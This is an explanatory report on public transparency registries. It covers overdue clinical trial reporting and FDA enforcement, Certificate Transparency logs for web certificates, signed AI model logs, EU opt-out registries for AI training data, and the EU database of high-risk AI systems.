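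Companies reported results on time more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Much of the failure therefore looks more like neglect than concealment. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, from TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trial results, similarly says that academics have little career incentive to write up a treatment that failed. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, and some of those companies may well have had something to hide.

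DeVito and colleagues could do all this from outside because the registry shows who owes results and when. A sponsor is also legally responsible for the accuracy of its own entry, so it cannot excuse itself by saying the completion date was wrong. The team put its calculations on a public website that lists overdue trials by sponsor. However, the duty to report results covered only about 7% of the 316,342 studies then on the registry. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results on the registry in October 2020. The tracking tool counted only four of them as breaches of the American law.

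### Fines nobody has had to pay

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that results are late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of enforcement under the new rules. In 2018 an FDA analyst told them that its goal was voluntary compliance.

The FDA must take several steps before it can impose a fine. It sends a "pre-notice" about a possible violation, reviews the case, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the violation. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The column for fines in the agency's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, is empty.

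Campaigners from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who still refused to comply. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In its announcement, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the figure at 21.5%. The gap shows that it is still hard to determine which trials the law covers. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose the period it had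 examined.

Both figures are better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019, but the counts may cover different trials, and older trials have had longer to report. Both figures also count late results as reported. Delay remains common even for successful drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that posting took more than a year on average. Some of those delays were probably lawful, since sponsors can get extensions for drugs not yet on the market.

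TranspariMED's founder, Till Bruckner, expects the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar ones have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the FDA to "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The letter to Duchesnay refers only to "potential noncompliance", the language of a first warning.

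### Why refusal worked better than fines

The journals brought in thousands of registrations within weeks, while more than half of the results due under the law were late or missing. One reason is that refusing a paper takes an editor almost no effort. The editor looks for a registration number and rejects the paper if there isn't one, and the researchers bear the consequences. Because the 11 journals acted together, none had to worry much about losing good papers to the others. The FDA, by contrast, can't fine anyone until its staff have searched each trial's files to establish that the law applies and then issued two rounds of warnings. TranspariMED blames much of this work on the way Congress wrote the law.

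The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, since filling in a registration form is much easier than preparing a full set of results. The journals also had better timing, because they demanded registration before the first patient enrolled, when the researchers still hoped for a finding worth publishing. After a trial fails, its sponsor may not want to publish, and then an editor's refusal is no longer a threat. The duty to post results begins at about that point, so enforcing it requires some other pressure.

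AI developers can sell access to a model without publishing a paper about it, so a journal that refused papers on unregistered models would mostly inconvenience academics. A comparable gatekeeper would have to control something developers need, as web browsers do for websites and the Chinese government does for companies that want to reach the Chinese public. It would also need a clear moment to ask for registration. In a clinical trial, that moment is when the first patient enrols. AI developers test and change their models continually, so a company could more easily run a safety test, see the result and only then declare what it had planned to measure.

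## Certificate Transparency: a public log that exposes tampering

Web browsers automatically enforce a rule like the medical journals', refusing to connect to a website whose certificate lacks receipts from public logs. This system, called Certificate Transparency, grew out of a 2011 hack of a Dutch company.

A certificate is a file that ties a website's name to an encryption key. When someone opens their bank's website, the site sends its certificate and the browser checks who signed it. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that is supposed to confirm that whoever requests a certificate controls the website. Browsers and operating systems come with lists of authorities they trust. Any of these authorities can generally issue a certificate for any website, so a single careless one can put visitors to any site at risk.

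### The break-in at DigiNotar

Hackers got into the servers of DigiNotar, one of these authorities, in June 2011. They issued their first false certificate on July 10, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, and eventually controlled all the company's certificate servers. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports a total of 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. Someone used the google.com certificate to impersonate Google to users in Iran and intercept their traffic. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses.

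DigiNotar revoked some of the certificates but kept the breach secret. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) recounts that the breach came out weeks later because someone in Iran got a browser warning while trying to log in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum. By the end of September DigiNotar was bankrupt. Google could not have found the false certificate by searching, because there was no public list of the certificates that authorities had issued.

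Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, proposed such a list in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). They asked authorities to publish every certificate in open logs, and expected browsers eventually to refuse any certificate missing from them. A website's owner could then search the logs for certificates nobody had requested. An authority could still issue a false certificate, but browsers would refuse it unless it was published in the logs.

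### How the log works

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to two or more logs. Each log checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority and returns a signed, dated receipt. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate, where the browser can check them.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure behind the earlier restaurant-inspection example. Each hash in the tree is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that produce the same hash.

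In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the bottom row of the tree holds their hashes, a, b, c and d. To make the row above, the log joins a to b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd. The root, at the top, is the hash of ab joined to cd. Changing a single letter of certificate C would change c, then cd, then the root. The log signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, and the result is called the signed tree head.

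Now suppose someone who has certificate C wants proof that it is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it works as follows:

1. They compute c from the certificate.
2. The log sends them two hashes, d and ab.
3. They hash c with d to get cd, and then ab with cd to get a root.
4. If this matches the signed root, C is in the log.

They never need to see A, B or D. Each doubling of the log adds one row to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof. For about a billion entries, the arithmetic is:

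2^30 = 1,073,741,824 entries → 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

So the proof is shorter than this explanation of it.

A consistency proof, also used in the inspection example, shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four certificates to seven. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the log sends only one hash, covering the three new certificates on the right. Someone who kept the old root combines it with that hash and checks that the result is the new root. Other sizes can require more hashes, but for a billion entries Laurie and colleagues' formula gives at most 31.

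### False entries and double versions

DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have been a valid log entry, because a trusted authority had signed it. Only someone who knew that Google had never requested it could have recognised it as false.

A public log exposes an unauthorised certificate only if someone is checking the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet directory service run by Cloudflare. Fina put them in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs itself and sells a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates, but it missed all 12. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons: its system did not raise alerts for certificates naming numerical addresses, its filters were too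 weak for the volume of entries, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare misfiled the first two reports it received.

Fina was apparently testing its own systems, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. But the certificates had been publicly visible, on and off, for a year and a half. In terms of the first section's calculation, all the entries were listed, but the share that anyone checked was close to zero.

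A dishonest log operator could also keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains the false certificate and the website's owner one that leaves it out. Each tree would pass every proof. To catch this, people have to compare the signed tree heads they have received. Two heads that conflict prove misconduct, since the operator signed both. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to "gossip" in this way but left the method for a later document.

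In practice, Google does much of the comparing. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program, run by the security team for Google's Chrome browser, that continually checks that logs include the certificates their operators promised to include and that their trees are consistent. In a newer practice called witnessing, independent parties check a log's growth and add their own signatures to its tree heads, so an operator would have to deceive the witnesses too.

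In the original design, a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within 24 hours, so someone could use a false certificate before it appears there. Newer logs add the certificate before they send the receipt.

### What browsers refuse

Chrome began requiring log receipts on January 1, 2015, for "extended validation" certificates, which involve extra identity checks. It extended the rule to most public certificates in 2018, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days generally needs receipts from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. The logs must have at least two different operators. Without the required receipts, the connection fails and the user sees a full-page warning. Safari also requires receipts.

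Chrome's certificate policy makes unlogged certificates useless for public websites, but it does not require authorities to log them. Since June 15, 2026, a separate policy, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), has required the authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate.

The early rule soon exposed unauthorized certificates from Symantec, a large certificate authority. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without permission (Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec said it came from internal testing and disclosed 23 such certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more with "a few minutes of work". A second audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that had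 never been registered.

The logs revealed only a few of these, because most kinds of certificate did not yet have to be logged. The rest came from Symantec's records, but only after outsiders could show that its first answer was incomplete. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority altogether. On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing "patterns of concerning behavior", as SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reported. Certificates issued up to July 31 kept working, which gave websites time to find another supplier. CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome* explains that Chrome applies the cut-off to the date on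 the log receipt. This makes the cut-off harder to evade, because an authority could backdate its own certificates but would need other companies' help to backdate the receipts.

Chunghwa said it hoped to regain Google's trust by March 2026. According to Focus Taiwan, a government official said there were "no security concerns", and users of Safari and Edge were unaffected. Google had made the decision on its own, but for most websites a certificate that fails in Chrome is not worth buying.

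Some software still accepts certificates without receipts. Chrome stops requiring receipts if it has not received an updated list of approved logs for 70 days, so that old installations do not reject certificates from new logs. Most software other than browsers never checks for receipts. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not, which is why Cloudflare called the discovery of Fina's certificates "a lucky one".

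### Who runs the logs, and what happens to old ones

According to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025), there were more than a dozen log services in June 2025, most of them run by certificate authorities. An authority cannot simply audit itself with its own log, because Chrome requires receipts from two operators. Outsiders can also test whether an operator runs its log honestly and reliably by using the log, so operators do not need a formal audit.

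Browser makers decide which logs to trust. Google tests applicants and expects them to be available 99% of the time, and its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets it remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sends applicants through Google's programme but can disqualify a log itself, according to Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*. Until April 2022, Chrome also required one receipt from a log run by Google. Dropping that rule removed a single point of failure, though a 2026 discussion, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that most large certificate authorities still mainly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

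Log operators cover their own costs. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues more than half of all publicly trusted certificates, asks for sponsors and donations. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reported that the organization's older logs cost nearly $1 million a year in cloud services, because each database held 7 to 10 terabytes and the logs had trouble serving many readers at once. A newer design stores the log as ordinary files. Its inventor, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, estimated that his own log would cost about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt expected its new logs to cost more than that but far less than the old ones, which it had replaced by September 2026.

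To limit growth, each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, often half a year. Once they have all expired, the operator freezes the log, publishes a last signed root and shuts it down. The Internet Archive now holds copies of many old logs, a role it took over from Google in January 2026 (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*). Shutdowns do not always go smoothly. When Valsorda announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that a log had gone offline, another engineer pointed out that Chrome still listed it as usable.

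A registry of AI models could not discard its entries as easily as a certificate log can. A certificate is no longer useful once it expires, but people may keep running a model for years after downloading it, and investigators may need its record even longer.

### Signed models and logs for AI

AI developers have adopted the signing part of this design. People usually download a model as a set of very large files, and they cannot tell by looking whether anyone has tampered with them. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The person downloading the model hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.

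A signature alone offers little protection if a thief has the publisher's key. Sigstore, a free public service for software developers, therefore ties each signature to an account, such as an email login, and records it in a public log, so publishers can watch for signatures they did not make. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concludes more generally that signatures become useful only with identities, agreed starting points for trust, and public records that people can monitor.

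Sigstore is in everyday use for open-source software, and the Go programming language has a similar log for its packages. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing AI models that works with Sigstore. Signing is still voluntary, and the software that runs models generally accepts unsigned ones, so nothing yet enforces signing the way browsers enforce certificate logging. Signatures also do little for people who use a model over the internet, since they never receive the files. A valid signature shows who released a model but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

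Researchers have proposed logging much more than files. *Atlas* (2025) would record datasets, models and the training steps that connect them, each with a signature, in a Merkle tree. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) would log descriptions of the tools that AI systems call, and *Right to History* (2026) would log what AI agents do. These are research designs, not public registries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* tests signed receipts for individual AI decisions, but by its own account its log has no witnesses or public service, and so gives only local evidence.

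*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) goes further towards ensuring that log entries are true. It proposes that when an AI system scores a grant application, a secure part of the processor would sign a record of the score and the model, instructions and scoring rules that produced it. The record would go into a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. An applicant could then verify that the agency used the approved model and did not alter the score afterwards, while the model stayed secret.

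The same method could record the results of safety tests, but it would not show that the developer had logged every test. A false certificate is useless until someone presents it to a browser, and the browser rejects it without a receipt. But a developer can run a test in private, dislike the result and log only the next attempt. Google also knew which certificates it had requested, while outsiders usually have no independent knowledge of how a model performed. For a log of test results to expose cheating, someone other than the developer would have to run the tests or at least see them all.

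### Does a blockchain add anything?

A blockchain also links its records with hashes, but it adds a procedure by which many computers agree on a single history, so no one operator decides what that history contains. This makes it harder to show different versions to different people, which is the main weakness of an ordinary log.

Some AI proposals put only the root of a Merkle tree on a blockchain. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), a developer gathers training records into such a tree and keeps the records themselves off the blockchain because they would keep growing. Anyone with a record and its proof can check the record against the root. But if the developer loses or withholds the records, no one can recover them from the root.

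*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) uses a simpler scheme without the blockchain. Each new version of a model that keeps changing after release is hashed together with the previous hash, so altering an old version changes every later hash. A single outside validator checks the chain. However, a developer could rewrite the whole chain and recompute every hash, and only someone who had kept an old hash would notice. Detecting this therefore depends on the validator's honesty and record-keeping.

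Witnesses address the same problem with fewer resources than a blockchain. If several independent organisations keep and sign a log's roots, an operator can show two versions of the log only by deceiving or corrupting enough of them. A blockchain might still appeal to parties who cannot agree on any witnesses, such as rival governments, but each of them could run its own witness.

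## Opt-out registries for AI training data

Photographers, writers and musicians who want to keep their work out of AI training need a way to identify copies of it, even when the size or format has changed. A hash can show whether anyone has altered a certificate or a model, but it identifies only an exact file. A start-up called Spawning began collecting opt-outs from artists a few years ago, and the European Commission now plans to pilot a registry that would identify copies of a work wherever they appear.

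### European law treats silence as consent

Developers copy enormous numbers of works to train a large model, many of them under copyright. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The copier must have lawful access to the work. The permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable signal for material on the public internet. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that the developer then needs the rightsholder's authorisation.

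The EU's AI Act builds on this rule by requiring anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for finding and respecting these refusals. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers AI training, although the AI Act assumes that it does. The first case to raise the question came from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the judges in November not to answer the questions on training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It still gives provisional views on them, including that training involves copying protected works. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending at the Court, according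 to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

### What a refusal loses when someone copies the work

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own website, and a stranger copies it to a forum.

She may have refused AI training in her site's robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, considers this the simplest and cheapest method for people who run their own sites. Website owners already used it widely to manage search engines. But her file covers only her own site. The forum has its own robots.txt, which she doesn't control. She has the same problem if she posts her pictures only on social media.

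An artist can refuse AI training in a picture's metadata, the information stored inside the file. The refusal can stay with copies of the picture, but Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out that some platforms, including X and Pinterest, remove it. The artist also has to add it to each picture separately and re-upload any that are already posted. A crawler, the software that collects pages for a developer, reads this metadata only after downloading the file.

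A registry can link an artist's opt-out to a code computed from her picture. When a developer finds a copy of the picture, on a forum for example, its software computes a code from the copy and searches the registry for a similar one. This works without metadata or knowledge of where the picture came from, but only if the artist has registered the picture, the copy is still similar enough to it, and the developer checks the registry.

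Developers often don't know where a work came from, because many start with a dataset that someone else compiled. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that such a dataset may contain only a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the images. One dataset can be used to train many models, so its compiler is well placed to pass opt-outs on to developers. Common Crawl, a foundation that gives away huge collections of web pages, has begun doing this. Many users of its data didn't know about the legal opt-out requests that publishers had been sending it, so Common Crawl (2025) published the full list.

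*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news media standards body IPTC, counts at least ten independent mechanisms for opting out of AI training, which are not always consistent with each other. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) compared several of them in 2025 using more than 17 criteria. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EUIPO considered none of them ideal, largely because none came with any enforcement.

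### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

Spawning ran a website called Have I Been Trained, where artists could search for their images in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ask developers to leave them out of future training. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reported that Spawning had collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks by March 2023. Just over 40,000 of these, or about one in 2,000, came from people using the website. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. LAION-5B lists more than five billion images, so the requests covered less than 2% of it.

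Stability AI announced that it would respect the list when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. The promise was voluntary and covered only that model, not the versions the company had already trained. Outsiders would have needed to see the training data to check whether the company kept its promise.

Spawning also proposed ai.txt, a version of robots.txt for AI training. IPTC's */ai.txt* found the file on the websites of only 4 of 502 publishers, although the advocacy group TCAI wrote that the AI community was "coalescing" around it.

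Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, criticises the registry for outages and slow lookups. It also objects that Spawning made fraud possible by not verifying who people were or whether they owned the works they listed, and that entering images or web addresses by hand could never cover the web. Bitkom's members are not neutral on this subject, but the objections seem fair. Like robots.txt, entries based on a web address also missed copies at other addresses.

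Spawning's Do Not Train registry has not become a standard tool. The most recent development listed in *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, is a new feature for the search website in September 2025. Spawning gathered millions of entries quickly with help from platforms, but it had no way to make developers consult them. Although Open Future argued that EU law supported these refusals, no authority had told developers that they must check the registry.

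### The Commission's feasibility study

A public registry might carry more authority. In April 2025 the European Commission awarded a contract to study one, according to the tender notice for its *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025). The Commission published the results in July 2026.

Researchers on an EU study combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, according to *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. They found that existing opt-outs were "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, and that developers' automated systems encountered contradictory signals. They concluded that an EU registry based on content fingerprints could be useful, particularly for works that have lost their metadata. These methods are good for learning what rightsholders and developers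 want, but they can't show how many developers would obey the registry or how often it would make mistakes on billions of files. The study recommends a pilot before any wider rollout (Preiss 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

The fingerprint would be the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. Anyone who has a file can compute its ISCC with free software, whereas a book's ISBN must come from an agency. Unlike an ordinary hash, the main part of an ISCC stays nearly the same for similar content. *Why content needs a fingerprint not just a watermark*, from the German broadcaster DW, says an ISCC can identify an image even from a screenshot. Other parts of the code cover the title and similar details, the meaning of the content, and the exact bytes of the file.

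Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* describes how the registry would work. To refuse, a rightsholder:

1. computes the work's ISCC,
2. creates a record in the registry, and
3. enters the refusal in that record.

A developer that has obtained a file computes its ISCC and checks it against the registry before training. If the rightsholder changes their mind, they update one record, and the change applies to every copy checked after that. The study also describes a second check, which works much like robots.txt and does not use fingerprints. In this check, the developer excludes whole websites before crawling them.

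The study recommends that the EUIPO run a central search service and that national bodies or collecting societies, which manage rights for groups of artists, accept registrations. Large publishers could submit records in bulk, and individuals could fill in a form. The registry would not store the works, sell licences or decide who owns what, though the study discusses procedures for handling disputes.

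Not verifying ownership keeps the registry manageable, but it also makes false entries easy. Anyone who can download a picture can compute its code and register a refusal in the owner's place. They would gain little from this now, because a false refusal only removes one picture from the training data. If AI companies started paying the people named in the registry for licences, people would have good reason to register pictures they don't own.

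### A working registry of free works

CommonsDB, a pilot that the Commission helped fund, has already built a registry on the ISCC. It registered about 6.5 million works in 18 months, against a target of five million, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*. People or institutions digitally sign the entries they make, which shows who made each claim but not whether it is true.

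*Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a complete copy of the CommonsDB registry fits on a Mac mini and answers lookups almost instantly. This addresses Bitkom's complaint about slow lookups. However, CommonsDB lists works in the public domain or under open licences, so it records permissions instead of refusals. The five suppliers of its entries, including the Rijksmuseum and the National Gallery of Denmark, know their collections and have little reason to lie. A refusal registry would have to take entries from millions of strangers, some of them in dispute with each other.

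The local copies also make enforcement harder. A developer can check its files without revealing what it holds, which protects trade secrets, but the registry's operator can't tell whether the developer checked anything. California's deletion platform at least records which data brokers have collected their deletion requests.

At the conference, in September 2026, a Commission official announced plans to pilot the opt-out registry with the EUIPO. Much about it remains undecided. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) criticises the study for leaving open how to govern the system. It calls for many separate registries, close to the people who know the works, with the EUIPO setting standards and certifying the registries. Posth has a commercial interest in the outcome because he works for Liccium, a CommonsDB partner that develops ISCC tools. STM, a publishers' association,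 expects a registry to be expensive and notes that it would not settle whether AI companies comply (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*). Creative Commons, which writes the best-known open licences, nonetheless calls for an EU registry of opt-outs in its submission *Key Issues* (2026).

### How many false matches to expect

Because the registry has to recognise altered copies, it must accept codes as matches when they are close but not identical. Two unrelated works will sometimes have close codes by chance.

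Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits, each of them 0 or 1, and two fingerprints count as a match if they differ in at most 8 bits. There are 2^64 possible codes, or about 18.4 billion billion. To find how many of them lie within 8 bits of a given code, add up the number of ways to change no bits, one bit, two bits and so on up to eight. The total is about 5.13 billion. If codes were random, the chance that two unrelated works match would be:

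5.13 × 10^9 / 1.84 × 10^19 ≈ 2.8 × 10^−10

That is 2.8 in 10 billion, which sounds negligible. But a developer with a billion crawled items would compare each of them with every work in the registry. If the registry holds ten million works, this means 10^16 comparisons:

10^16 × 2.8 × 10^−10 ≈ 2.8 million false matches

A stricter rule that allowed matches to differ in at most 4 bits would reduce the expected number of false matches to about 370, but it would miss more altered copies.

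A developer could simply drop all 2.8 million false matches, which make up at most 0.28% of the billion items. But the same error rate would be far too high for a publisher that wanted to use matches to demand payment.

The calculation assumes random codes, but many real works resemble each other, such as tourists' photographs of the same monument from the same spot, or scanned pages of text. The true number of false matches could therefore be much higher. Bitkom lists collisions among its objections to the ISCC. Requiring a second part of the code to match would remove many false matches, though fewer than if the parts were independent. A pilot on real crawled data would give a better estimate of the error rate than this kind of calculation.

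### How often crawlers obey

Measurements of compliance so far concern robots.txt. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers changed the file on their own servers in stages. They first asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between page visits, then to visit only certain pages, and finally asked most bots not to visit any. They compared each bot's behaviour before and after each change, since a slow bot might wait 30 seconds anyway. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, AI search crawlers scored between 0.35 and 0.90, depending on the rule.

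Other results are mixed too. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations due to impostors using another bot's name. It cites a second in which the major AI crawlers generally obeyed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews the research and notes that compliance varies by type of bot. Creative Commons claims that there is "no respect" for tools such as robots.txt, which is a stronger claim than these results support. But studies of bots that identify themselves miss any crawler that poses as an ordinary visitor, so they probably overstate compliance.

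Even if every crawler complied with an opt-out, the developer might still train on the work using a copy from another site or an old dataset.

### The Code of Practice and the missing list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version of it that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, shows to be workable. They also promise to follow other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that emerge from an EU process.

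The Commission began a consultation for that process around the turn of 2026. It wanted a list of protocols that are up to date, technically workable and widely adopted by rightsholders, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. A workshop followed on 2 June, and the Commission published a summary within about a week, CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) reports. The participants disagreed and the Commission postponed a second workshop, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology industry policy site. The Commission does not seem to have published an agreed list since.

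The same article sets out the developers' main objection, that different signals can contradict each other. A website might use a newer protocol called TDMRep to refuse all mining, while its robots.txt file allows OpenAI's crawler. The article argues that this puts the developer in serious legal uncertainty and that the Commission should leave the work to the IETF. However, some of these conflicts may be deliberate. A publisher that has sold a licence to OpenAI could reasonably let in OpenAI's crawler and refuse everyone else. Developers could also treat any refusal as final unless they have a licence. They would then not have to guess, though they would lose some works whose owners were happy to share them.

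The study treats a registry as an addition to the existing methods, so a registry alone would not remove these contradictions. Someone would still have to decide which signal takes precedence when the registry and a website conflict.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, including a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can look for its own domain in the summary, but a photographer whose picture was posted on a forum would learn at most that the developer had crawled the forum. The Commission recommends that developers give rightsholders more detail about specific domains on request, but this is voluntary.

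### The burden on creators

In December 2024 the British government proposed a similar exception for AI training, with a right to opt out, and considered a do-not-train registry as one way to exercise that right. According to Pinsent Masons, people who responded to the consultation objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out for every copy of their work on every platform, especially with existing tools, and the government shelved the plan and decided to gather more evidence before changing copyright law.

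A fingerprint registry would make opting out much less work, because one entry covers every similar copy. Software could also register a photographer's whole archive at once. But creators would still have to learn that the registry exists and enter each new work, and those who never heard of it would count as having agreed to training. Many creators think companies should have to ask before using their work, so no improvement to an opt-out registry can satisfy them.

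Treaty law also limits what a registry can require. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not let countries make foreign authors register before they can enjoy their rights. The Commission says it wants to respect this, and under the study's proposal rightsholders could opt out in other ways. A developer therefore could not treat a missing entry as proof of consent and would still have to check robots.txt and metadata.

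The Commission is reviewing the copyright directive. Its latest consultation, which covered AI among other subjects, closed on 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

### Models that have already learned from the work

Adding a work to an opt-out registry can keep it out of future training runs, but cannot remove what existing models have learned from it. Retraining a large model without one photograph would cost far more than the photograph is worth, and nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

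If a refusal registry timestamped each entry, as CommonsDB does, a rightsholder in a later dispute could show that a refusal was on record before a developer began collecting data, because developers' training summaries must include the collection period. The rightsholder would still have to prove that the developer used the work.

Developers also reuse datasets, so they may train on a work that was added to the registry after they downloaded it. Requiring developers to check the registry again before every major training run would catch these later opt-outs. California similarly requires data brokers to repeat their deletions.

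## The European Union's public database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which makes developers respect copyright opt-outs, also sets up a public database of AI systems that can seriously affect people's lives. The company behind a system has to register it before selling it, so a missing entry here doesn't imply permission.

The database covers the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. In biometrics, for example, software that recognises people's emotions generally counts as high-risk, but software that checks whether someone is who they claim to be does not. The act also treats some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices,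 as high-risk, but the database does not include those systems.

### Who registers and what they enter

Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system must register itself and the system before launch. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Public authorities must also register each high-risk system they use. Private companies that use one, such as banks and employers, may register voluntarily, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A job applicant could therefore find out that a recruitment tool exists, but usually not which employers use it.

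Article 71 puts the European Commission in charge of the database and requires most of it to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

Annex VIII lists the information each party must enter in the database. The act requires less information for police, migration and border systems, which are registered in a non-public section.

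| Who files | In the public section | In the closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, name, purpose, data used and how the system works, status, countries, any outside certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contact details, name, purpose, status, countries |
| Provider that judges its Annex III system not high-risk | Contact details, name, purpose, legal condition for the exemption, status | The same, without the condition |
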